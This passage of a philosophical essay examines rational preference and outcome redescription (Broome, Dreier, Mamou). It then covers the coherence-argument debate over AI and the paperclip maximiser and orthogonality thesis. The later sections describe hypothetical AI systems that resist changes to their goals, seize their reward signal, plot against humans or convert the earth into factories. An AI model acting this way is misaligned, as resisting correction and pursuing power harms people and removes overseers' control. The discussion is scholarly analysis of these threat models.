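Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to form a cycle, like the tenant's preferences among her three flats.

Maurice denies that it is one. If he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, nobody will think less of him, but if he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward. He therefore counts these as separate outcomes, and ranks all four in order:

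1. Home, when Rome was on offer
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when mountaineering was on offer

This ranking is transitive and fits all three of his choices. Broome worried that anyone could make an excuse like Maurice's, though he did not insist that Maurice's was a bad one. Suppose Maurice gives no reason and says only that every holiday is a different outcome depending on what he turned down for it. His three choices now involve six outcomes, two for each holiday, and each outcome appears in only one choice. Transitivity applies only where preferences share an outcome, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C, so it never applies to Maurice's choices. We can assign 1 to whatever he picks and 0 to whatever he rejects, and the numbers will fit however he chooses.

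Broome called this the *emptiness problem*. If people can redescribe outcomes freely, no set of choices is intransitive, so the moderate Humean has nobody to criticise. The constraint on means has a similar gap, because it applies only to someone who has no preference between the acts themselves. A poisoner who picks the least reliable of three poisons can always say that he prefers using that one.

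### When redescription is reasonable

We can't solve the problem by banning redescription, because people sometimes care about what else was on offer. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on whether there is another apple, which violates standard conditions for consistent choice, but she isn't confused, because to her taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

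Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, tells a version of the story in which the guest's choices form a cycle like Maurice's. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when choosing between a big apple and a small one, she takes the small one and leaves the big one for her host.

Sen also described someone who would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. The extra option gives him information about the acquaintance's house. His preferences needn't depend on the menu, since he would always rather stay at home than have tea in a house where people take cocaine. Even a strict critic should allow this redescription, because it reflects a change in his beliefs. The apple case is harder, because the guest learns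 nothing from the second apple.

Bossert and Suzumura explain the apple case without adding outcomes. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require the person to choose the best of the remaining options according to a single preference relation. The guest can then prefer an apple to nothing on every menu, while etiquette forbids taking the last one. But they place almost no limit on what a norm may forbid, so we could say that Maurice follows a norm against whatever he doesn't choose, and he would be consistent again. They don't claim that every such norm is desirable. We need some further standard to distinguish good manners from a convenient excuse.

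### Broome's two remedies

Broome suggested two standards. Under his *principle of individuation*, two outcomes count as different if and only if there is a rational ground for preferring one to the other. Under *rational requirements of indifference*, Maurice could instead distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but he would have to be indifferent between any two unless some difference between them made it rational to prefer one.

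Suppose that looking like a coward is not a good reason to prefer one week at home to another. By the principle of individuation, Maurice has only three outcomes, and his preferences among them form a cycle. Under a requirement of indifference, he has four outcomes and must rank the two ways of staying at home equally, but he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom. He is irrational under both principles. If looking like a coward is a good reason, he is rational under both. So we can't say whether Maurice is consistent until we decide whether it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward.

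Both remedies rule out some preferences because of their content, so a Humean cannot accept either. A requirement of indifference could also forbid Parfit's hedonist from preferring agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on a Wednesday just because of the day. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

### Asking Maurice what he cares about

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, hoped that decision theory could serve as an account of practical rationality, and thought that it must play a large part in any Humean account. He therefore needed a way to limit redescription without judging Maurice's concerns. As Mamou reports, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home *because* he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it but doesn't care about the alternatives, his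 preferences are irrational.

If he does care, he should have a preference between mountaineering and staying at home with Rome on offer. He could never face this choice, because Rome is not on offer when he is choosing between mountaineering and home. If Maurice would really like a week at home, and goes climbing only to avoid looking like a coward, he will prefer staying at home with Rome on offer to mountaineering. Since he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home with mountaineering on offer, he must distinguish the two ways of staying at home. In effect, Dreier asks whether Maurice actually prefers one way of staying at home to the other, whereas Broome asks whether it would be rational to.

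Mamou objects that the test is neither necessary nor sufficient. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. For her, Rome is the option that comes in two versions. Nothing suggests that she would prefer home to mountaineering in Dreier's impossible choice, so she fails his test, although her preferences seem sensible.

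Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she enjoys the relief of having avoided homesickness so much that she would rather stay at home with Rome on offer than go mountaineering. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks she passes for the wrong reason, because her cycle comes from how she feels about Rome. This objection is weaker, because Alanis does distinguish two ways of staying at home, and that is enough to make her ranking transitive, whatever first led her to choose as she did.

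Mauricette does show that Dreier would have to ask about more than one impossible choice. Three holidays with two possible alternatives each make six outcomes and fifteen pairs, and only three of those pairs are choices anyone could face. Mamou finds it implausible that Maurice must consider the other twelve before he can defend his preferences. But a standard can be laborious to check and still be right, just as consistency is a standard for beliefs even though nobody can check all of theirs.

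### Whether decision theory can leave the description to the agent

Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theory takes the description of a choice as given and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball assumes that the gambler wants only the money. If he also likes looking at red balls, we have to add that to the outcomes before applying the theory. Likewise, Maurice's preferences are irrational if three outcomes capture everything that matters to him, but not if it takes four. He cannot claim that both descriptions are complete, but decision theory has no way of choosing between them. Mamou concludes that Broome made something like a category mistake, because moderate Humeanism concerns preferences among outcomes that are already described, and neither permits nor forbids limits on how to describe them.

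An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows that people's choices can depend on how the options are described. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die to the certainty that 400 die. If they care only about how many people live and die, they have chosen differently between the same two programmes. As Mamou points out, calling them inconsistent assumes that they see "saved" and "not dead" as the same outcome. The natural way to find out is to show them that the numbers match and ask whether the wording matters to them.

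Even in Jeffrey's theory, where the desirability of a proposition is the same however we divide it up, someone still has to say which proposition an agent is evaluating. Suppose Maurice gives 10 to staying at home without looking like a coward, 8 to Rome, 6 to mountaineering and 0 to staying at home and looking like a coward. If he thinks he is equally likely to look like a coward or not when he stays at home, then staying at home is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. On these numbers, he prefers both Rome and mountaineering to home, and there is no cycle. But once he knows the alternative, he is no longer evaluating "home" in general. He compares 10 for home with 8 for Rome, or 0 for home with 6 for mountaineering, so he chooses home over Rome and mountaineering over home, as before.

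Mamou proposes a separate theory of how to represent choices, and concedes that a general argument against Humeans might succeed there. His reply therefore moves Broome's question to an earlier stage without answering it. Broome was right if that theory distinguishes outcomes by what is worth caring about, but the Humean can accept the theory if it distinguishes them by what the agent cares about.

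Broome's argument succeeds against anyone who hopes to find incoherence in choices alone. A moderate Humean who adopts a broader version of Dreier's test can still criticise Maurice if he has merely made up an excuse, but she has to accept that people have preferences that none of their choices could reveal. She must also count anyone whose concerns are fine-grained enough as coherent, however silly those concerns are. For example, Maurice is coherent if he sincerely minds staying at home only when the alternative begins with an M. Broome would find that hard to accept, but it shouldn't trouble a Humean who already agrees with Street about the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays.

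### Why desires should fit together at all

*Moral Motivation*, a blog post defending objective reasons for action, gives a different argument against moderate Humeans. Consistency matters for beliefs because beliefs aim at truth, and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. Desires don't aim at truth, and a desire isn't defective just because nothing will satisfy it, so the post concludes that a Humean has no reason to want desires to cohere.

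The post makes a related argument about desires at different times. A student who wants to go to a party the night before a test should consider how unhappy she will be if she fails. But Odysseus is right to have himself tied to the mast, even though he knows that when he hears the Sirens he will want above all to sail to them. According to the post, the difference is that passing the test is objectively good and sailing to the Sirens is objectively bad. A Humean can instead say that Odysseus will be glad he resisted once he is out of earshot, so most of his desires over time favor being tied to the mast.

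She can also answer the general challenge with the example of the tenant, who paid her landlord £300 and ended up in the flat where she started. The tenant's preferences defeat one another, which is worse than going unsatisfied. But this answer assumes that the tenant regards living in flat C after three moves as the same outcome as never having left. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

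### Utility over whole histories

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used an extreme form of this redescription to criticise a common argument about advanced AI, that because such systems will be coherent they will pursue goals in the world. Take any policy, meaning a rule that determines what an agent does after every possible history, and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

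Suppose a utility function gives a robot one point for each step on which it acts as its policy dictates. A robot whose policy is to twitch on the floor for 100 steps scores 100 by doing so. Any other sequence of 100 actions scores less, so the robot maximises this function. If an action can end the run early, the function must also give no points after the robot first departs from its policy. Otherwise a robot whose policy takes it over a cliff at the third step could lose one point by stopping at the edge and gain many more afterwards.

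This applies Maurice's excuse to every choice. Each outcome includes the whole past and the action itself, so no two choices share an outcome and they can never conflict. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, summarises the argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply that a system is goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound, but holds that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Because some utility function fits any behaviour, it is also hard to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

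Shah's construction does not make the axioms trivial, because someone's stated preferences among gambles over entire histories could still violate independence. But nobody can face a choice between two complete histories with different pasts, just as Maurice cannot face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative is Rome.

### Restricting the outcomes

The claim that an agent maximises utility has content only if we decide, before looking at its behaviour, which features of an outcome can matter. The simplest restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on how that state came about. For the tenant, let an outcome be the flat she lives in and the money she has. If she starts in flat C with £1,000, her three moves imply that she prefers flat C with £700 to flat C with £1,000.

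Even now, a utility function could fit her choices if she liked being poorer, so we need to know that she wouldn't give her landlord £300 for nothing. We also need to know that she isn't indifferent to everything, because a function that assigns the same number to everything makes every choice a best choice. Given these facts about what she wants, no utility function fits her behaviour, and we can conclude this without deciding whether she is right to want light, low rent or money.

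The restriction is too strong as a general requirement of rationality, though. A hiker may want to walk up a mountain instead of taking the cable car to the same summit, and a parent may want to give away a car by a fair coin toss. Neither is irrational for caring about how things come about. The restriction makes more sense as an assumption about a particular agent, and we need evidence for it. For example, if engineers train an AI system by scoring the states it brings about, they will tend to weed out policies that waste energy going in circles. This gives us reason to expect the trained system to act as if it had preferences about such states, but that reason comes from the training, not from utility theory.

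### Coherence with an agent's actual preferences

Grace replied to Shah that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can rationalise its behaviour. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases above all others. But if the program internally favours better memberships and lower costs, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards.

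This is close to Dreier's reply on behalf of Maurice, and it also requires preferences that exist apart from behaviour. Grace illustrates the point with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is likely to move once its couple agree. The comparison is persuasive for systems that have identifiable parts working towards different outcomes. Grace accepts that coherence arguments may not apply at all to a creature that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

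Grace also objects that Shah's argument concerns only what is logically possible. Every sequence of actions may be compatible with coherence, but some may still be much more likely than others in agents that become more coherent. Suppose a creature values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, depending on the comparison. If it becomes consistent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue balls more effectively. Grace offers this as a guess about how such changes usually happen, and admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have been under that pressure for a very long time, and their choices among gambles are still incoherent.

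Such pressure would not remove an arbitrary end. Grace notes that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on every other day is already coherent, so it has no obvious reason to change. If the creature is an AI system, its owner might have a reason to change it. Suppose she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the system then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The two of them together could have done better.

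## The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis, 2003 to 2014

A system that pays extra for red balls on Tuesdays has an odd goal, but it may still be good at getting red balls. Writers on AI asked whether a machine far more intelligent than any person could have a goal that nearly everyone would find pointless, and making paperclips became their standard example.

### Who thought of it first

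In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best human minds at almost everything. Bostrom suggested that well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a mistake in the design of its goal system. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, and would turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

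A few months earlier, in March 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, had told the Extropians mailing list that the hostile AIs he had in mind would use computational intelligence to make endless paperclips, but would lack any quality that might make them less disturbing. Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credit him with the first mention. But Bostrom presented his paper that summer and must have written it some time before, so the dates don't show who had the idea first. The paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips.

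In an earlier mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2001) pointed readers to a similar example, the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", named after an unsolved problem in mathematics. Multicore and colleagues describe a machine whose only goal is to solve this problem and which might turn all available matter into computers to do it.

### How the machine chooses

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the machine a precise utility function, which is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. The machine takes whichever action it expects to produce the highest total. To keep the numbers small, we can count in clip-years instead of seconds. Suppose the machine controls one factory and has evaluated three plans:

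| Plan | What the machine expects | Expected clip-years |
|---|---|---|
| Bend plain wire | 10 million clips that last 20 years | 200 million |
| Coat the wire with zinc | 6 million clips that last 50 years | 300 million |
| Study metallurgy first | 40% chance of 20 million clips that last 60 years, otherwise 2 million that last 50 years | 540 million |

The machine prefers zinc to plain wire, although zinc will give it fewer clips, and it prefers studying metallurgy to both. It studies metals only for the sake of the clips, not out of curiosity. Because its utility is proportional to clip-years, it also accepts a 60% chance of ending up with only 100 million clip-years, a risk that a more cautious agent might reject.

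The machine could go wrong in several ways. If a supplier has forged the test results for zinc, the machine's estimate is false, but it has not reasoned badly. If only one in ten such research projects in its own records succeeded, and it has no reason to think this one is different, then 40% is an unreasonable estimate. At 10%, studying metallurgy is worth 0.1 × 1,200 + 0.9 × 100 = 210 million clip-years, and coating the wire is better. If it gives success a probability of 40% and failure 70%, its beliefs are incoherent. If it works everything out correctly but then bends plain wire, it has not taken the best means to its own end. We can criticise the machine for any of these errors except the first without asking whether paperclips are worth having.

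Suppose an engineer tells the machine that paperclips are worthless. If she means that nobody will buy them, this could matter, because the factory may need the money for steel. But if she means that they aren't worth making, she hasn't found an error in any of the machine's estimates. The machine doesn't have to believe that paperclips are valuable. It could agree that nobody has a use for six million clips and still coat the wire, because its estimates concern only how many clips there will be and how long they will last. To call the machine irrational, she needs a standard for judging ends, such as Parfit's.

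In 2004, Keith Henson suggested on another mailing list that such a machine might start to think about what paperclips are for. It could then switch from metal clips to plastic ones or to report covers, and eventually to magnetic media, which would remove the need to hold papers together. Yudkowsky (2004) asked why any of this would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Henson's reasoning would suit a stationer, who sells clips for holding papers together. The machine might switch to plastic if its utility function counts plastic clips, but it would gain nothing by making report covers.

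Yudkowsky assumed a machine that keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its calculation of utility. A programmer could replace clip-years with stamp-years in such a machine without changing its knowledge of zinc. He suspected that Henson was thinking of a system that does not cleanly separate the two, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement. So the example is clear partly because we imagine a machine that does separate them.

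Multicore and colleagues argue that turning the earth into paperclips would be stupid for people, who would lose life, love and variety, but that the machine has none of these among its goals. This is their reply to the objection that such behaviour is more like super-stupidity than superintelligence.

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom generalised the example into the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any degree of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. He repeated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph on which each point represents a logically possible agent. One such agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

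Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to predict, plan and reason from ends to means, and he argues that an agent can search for good plans whatever its end is. He thinks we underestimate how much minds could vary because we compare people only with one another. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds.

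Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. Even if it can store a description of the goal, it may lack the processing power to use it in making decisions, and then it arguably doesn't have the goal. And a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The limits on memory and processing only rule out simple minds with complicated goals, so they don't exclude the paperclip maximiser, which is highly intelligent and has a simple goal.

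The thesis would be easier to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, but Bostrom did not rely on this. He argued that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them. He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them.

Bostrom wrote "intelligence" instead of "rationality" because some philosophers use "rationality" to mean more than skill in choosing means. Parfit's hedonist could plan superbly, and so be highly intelligent, even if his indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational. Bostrom therefore took no position on whether it is. He could also grant that wanting nothing but paperclips is irrational and still expect the machine to build its factories, because he was trying to work out what such systems would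 do, and an irrational system can be very powerful.

This definition does not make the thesis trivially true, because becoming good at prediction and planning might in fact bring other abilities with it, including whatever ability Parfit thought the hedonist lacked. Bostrom has to assume that a mind could plan extremely well without that ability.

Intelligence in Bostrom's sense does not require complete coherence. A bookmaker can exploit an agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, but Bostrom points out that such an agent loses little if it never bets. Suppose the paperclip machine would need ten years of computing to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. It might well make more paperclips by leaving some in, and would then have good reason to keep inconsistencies that we would criticise.

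### Why the machine would keep its goal

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a machine with an absurd goal would have reason to keep it even as it became more intelligent. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, and changing a goal will usually make the original one less likely to be achieved. If the paperclip machine could rewrite its own program and become a stamp collector, it might expect 540 million clip-years by staying as it is and perhaps none by changing. It would have plenty of stamps after the change, but they don't affect the decision because it still judges its options by clip-years when it decides.

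Yudkowsky and others give the same argument in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and expects that more of them would if he took it. The argument therefore applies to good ends as well as bad ones. When Bostrom wrote that it is generally irrational to change one's own top goal deliberately, he meant that doing so is a poor means to the goal one already has.

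In 2012, Bostrom called this reason to preserve one's goals *goal-content integrity* and described four situations in which an agent might change its goals after all:

- Others may not trust the agent to keep its side of a bargain. It could then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify that it has done so.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to satisfy or frustrate them.
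- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as to become compassionate.
- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is worth. The machine might delete long instructions for counting paperclips on a planet it will almost certainly never reach.

People also knowingly change their ends. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake. In 2003 Bostrom had applied his argument to machines with an explicit top goal, and said it need not apply to people, who may not have a clear one. The argument is also consistent with a machine's goals changing by accident or because someone else rewrites them.

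### From ideal agents to agents that people could build

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He began by conceding that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient. Another agent might have a goal so complicated that it takes twenty years to check what the goal is. Armstrong excluded goals of these kinds and claimed only that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal. Yudkowsky later made a similar restriction, saying in a summary that Caplan (2016) quotes that intelligence can be directed toward any "compact" goal.

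Armstrong started with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives rewards and considers every computable hypothesis about how its environment works, giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. In simplified form, it follows the policy π that maximises

Σ w(μ) × E[total reward | π, μ]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses μ, and w(μ) is the weight of each. The formula is the same whatever the rewards are for. If we reward AIXI for paperclips, it looks for ways to get more rewards by making paperclips, and if we reward it for curing patients, it uses the same method to find cures.

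AIXI is incomputable, so nobody could run it. It also pursues its reward signal rather than paperclips, so if it could seize control of the signal, it could reward itself without making any paperclips. Arbital's article notes that even a computable variant of AIXI can have goals only about its sensory input, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. Armstrong mentioned that measuring goals raises subtle problems, but set them aside.

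To get from AIXI to agents that could exist in our world, Armstrong imagined a being with AIXI's impossible resources designing a physically possible machine to pursue some goal G. If the being could succeed, such a machine can exist, even though the being itself can't. But the best possible machine for G might still be a poor one, so the thought experiment doesn't prove that an efficient machine can exist. Armstrong's case depends more on what follows from denying that one can. Someone who denies it would have to hold that no training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with goal G, and that human society would fail to design one even with huge resources and a million years. They would also have to hold that a wealthy society determined to achieve G could not do so, which Armstrong thought contradicted everything we know about human nature.

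Armstrong then asked which agents people could build, assuming they could build a machine as capable as a human. If the machine's program contained an explicit utility function, its builders could simply replace that function. Neural networks and human beings do not have one, so he looked for other methods. People's ends already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a machine that copied someone's brain could have that person's ends.

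People also pursue things as means, especially under threat. A man held at gunpoint will fill in forms very carefully, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong proposed building the threat into the machine. One component would measure progress towards G and punish the rest of the system when there was too little. The rest of the system would value its own survival above all, so it would work for G. We could say that the whole machine has G as its end, or that most of the machine has survival as its end and pursues G as a means, and its work might look the same either way.

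Armstrong's argument about machines that surpass humans uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A less capable machine that wants paperclips could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that produces the most clips. He argued that the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. This works best if the oracle can also suggest plans, since otherwise the pair can choose only among actions that the weaker machine thinks of. But it is hard to explain why a system should be able to predict the results of actions only if it has certain goals of its own.

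Armstrong accepted that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines we could build. There might be some goals that we could not give to any superintelligence, even though a superintelligence with those goals could exist. He thought it much less likely that all the superintelligences we built would end up with one of a few goals, because designers who foresaw this would try to prevent it.

### Whether a strange goal is a handicap

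A paperclip maximiser might exist but be less capable than other machines, for example because it needs a blind spot to stop it noticing how pointless its goal is. Arbital's article therefore distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that an agent with such a goal can exist, from a strong form, that pursuing paperclips intelligently involves no difficulty beyond working out how to make them.

To test this, the article describes a case in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty, and we would still remember to eat. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same problem. According to the strong form of the thesis, it can do so at least as well as we could for money, or as well as a superintelligent version of us could.

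Some goals would remain out of reach even if someone paid us to pursue them. SHA-512 is a *hash function*, which turns any data into a string of 512 bits that looks random. Suppose a machine's goal is for the hash of a digital description of the whole universe's quantum state to be 0 as often as possible. If each state has a random-looking hash, the chance of getting 0 is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴, and we know no way to improve it. The machine would fail, and so would we if aliens paid us to try. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, either. Both cases are consistent with the thesis, which is only that the agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

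The article also considers an argument from the number of possible minds. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to specify a mind in a million bits, so it seems likely that some of them want paperclips. But a critic could argue in the same way that some of them believe that 2 + 2 = 5. That belief might badly handicap a mind, for instance by causing it to order the wrong amount of wire, whereas a mind that prefers paperclips to people can use the same arithmetic and metallurgy as anyone else. This difference seems to me a better reason to accept the strong form than the number of possible minds.

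Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thought that the article's supporters were too confident. In the comments, he asked whether they meant only that a crude search with unlimited computing power could pursue any goal, or that an agent with any goal could be about as *efficient* as other agents. He thought it very likely that such an agent could be at least half as efficient as others, but he considered 99% confidence far too high even for this weaker claim. One of his reasons, which the article reports, was that a powerful system may need to retrain parts of itself, and perhaps it can supervise this properly only if its goal is a direct function of its sense data. Christiano thought that if such a system could not have some goal, that goal was much more likely to be human values than paperclips.

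### What actual machines will want

Suppose a paperclip maximiser rewrites its program a hundred times, becomes more intelligent each time, and still wants paperclips. The fact that such an intelligent machine still wants them is not evidence about whether its end is justified. Arbital's article explains that the machine considered only which program would lead to the most paperclips, and never whether paperclips are worth having. A follower of Parfit can therefore accept that the machine is possible and still call its end irrational, while a Humean needs some other argument to show that it isn't.

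We also can't infer from the thesis which goals machines are likely to have. Bostrom's graph includes every possible agent, however unlikely anyone is to build it. He noted that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy, and he thought that making paperclips would be easier to build in as a goal than human values. Armstrong expected the builders of the first AIs to aim at a narrow range of goals. He thought the thesis was mainly a warning to them that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

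Bostrom suggested predicting a particular machine's goals from how it came to exist. If its designers are skilled, it will probably have the goal they intended, and if they copied a human brain, it may have that person's motives. We can also predict some of its behaviour without knowing its final goal, since resources and survival are useful for almost any goal.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used paperclips to illustrate different ways a machine might get its goal. In Bostrom's story, the programmers give the machine the wrong goal by mistake. According to Multicore and colleagues, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose builders gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes produced one that seems arbitrary to us. To find out how likely that is, we would have to study how machines acquire goals as they become more capable.

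## Objections that intelligence shapes goals, 2012 to 2026

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that a very intelligent machine could not go on wanting only paperclips, while others argue only that it probably would not. The second objection does not contradict Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the thesis's supporters also confuse possibility with likelihood. They defend the claim that intelligent minds with strange goals could exist, then write as if we should expect almost no relation between intelligence and motives. Evidence about which minds are likely can refute that expectation without refuting the claim about possibility.

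### Moral truths

Suppose it is simply true that people matter more than paperclips. A machine that understood physics, economics and psychology better than anyone would presumably find this out too, and we might expect it to close its factories when it did. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent will come to know them.
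3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them, whatever else it wants.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. An argument from them shows that highly intelligent paperclip maximisers are impossible only if the claims hold for every mind above some level of intelligence. If moral knowledge only usually changes what an agent wants, such machines are rare but still possible.

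Bostrom did not dispute the first premise but questioned the other two. A man may know that he ought to visit his sick mother, feel drawn to go, and still spend the evening in the pub. Similarly, a machine might have some desire to spare people and a much stronger standing desire for paperclips. The third premise must therefore be that moral knowledge outweighs any competing desire a mind could have. Theories that tie desire to beliefs about value, such as Broome's, don't establish this, because they describe what a *rational* agent desires, and a machine that falls short of that standard may still be very good at running a factory.

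Bostrom challenged the second premise by suggesting that an agent could reason flawlessly about how to achieve its goals but lack some faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. Similarly, a tone-deaf engineer can predict the frequencies in a concert hall without hearing that a chord is sour. Bostrom added that some powerful systems might have nothing that corresponds to beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how moral beliefs affect desires would not apply to them.

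A moral realist can reply that nobody sees or touches mathematical truths any more than moral ones, yet the machine will certainly master mathematics. But the machine needs sound arithmetic to make paperclips, whereas being wrong about whether people matter wouldn't reduce the number it makes. It does need to know what people *believe* about right and wrong to predict whether they will try to stop it, but an opinion survey would be more useful for this than a true moral theory. This doesn't prove that the machine would stay ignorant of moral truths, because abilities that develop for one purpose often serve others, as human brains can do number theory although they didn't evolve for it.

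How surprising a missing moral faculty would be depends on what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts researchers who see it as one universal capacity with researchers who see it as many abilities, each suited to its own setting. Desert ants, for example, find their way home over featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction, a method that would work badly in a forest. A superb planner with no moral sense is not very strange if intelligence is a collection of such abilities, but would need more explanation if it is a single capacity. However, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known measure of that single capacity scores agents on how well they achieve goals across many environments, so it does not test for moral insight.

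*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a more modest objection. It concedes that the case for an amoral superintelligence seems strong when applied to the machine's final goal, but finds it weak when applied to how the machine pursues that goal. Bostrom's thesis is consistent with a machine whose only final goal is to get paperclips but that would not lie to get them.

Moral knowledge would not necessarily make the machine safe for us either. As Häggström points out, Bostrom considered the case where the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. A machine that acted on it would convert matter into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are a poor arrangement for this, so the machine would have a moral reason to replace us.

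### Reflecting on a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine a common argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first needs *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it, and the second needs *instrumental* intelligence, skill in reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. This objection does not appeal openly to moral truths.

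On this view, general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program cannot do this. It may beat every human player, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, so it is not a threat to anyone. It would become dangerous only if it could consider that wider world and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off.

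Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program which works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. In the usual story, this program never thinks "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can step back far enough to consider such plans could not also ask whether winning is worth it.

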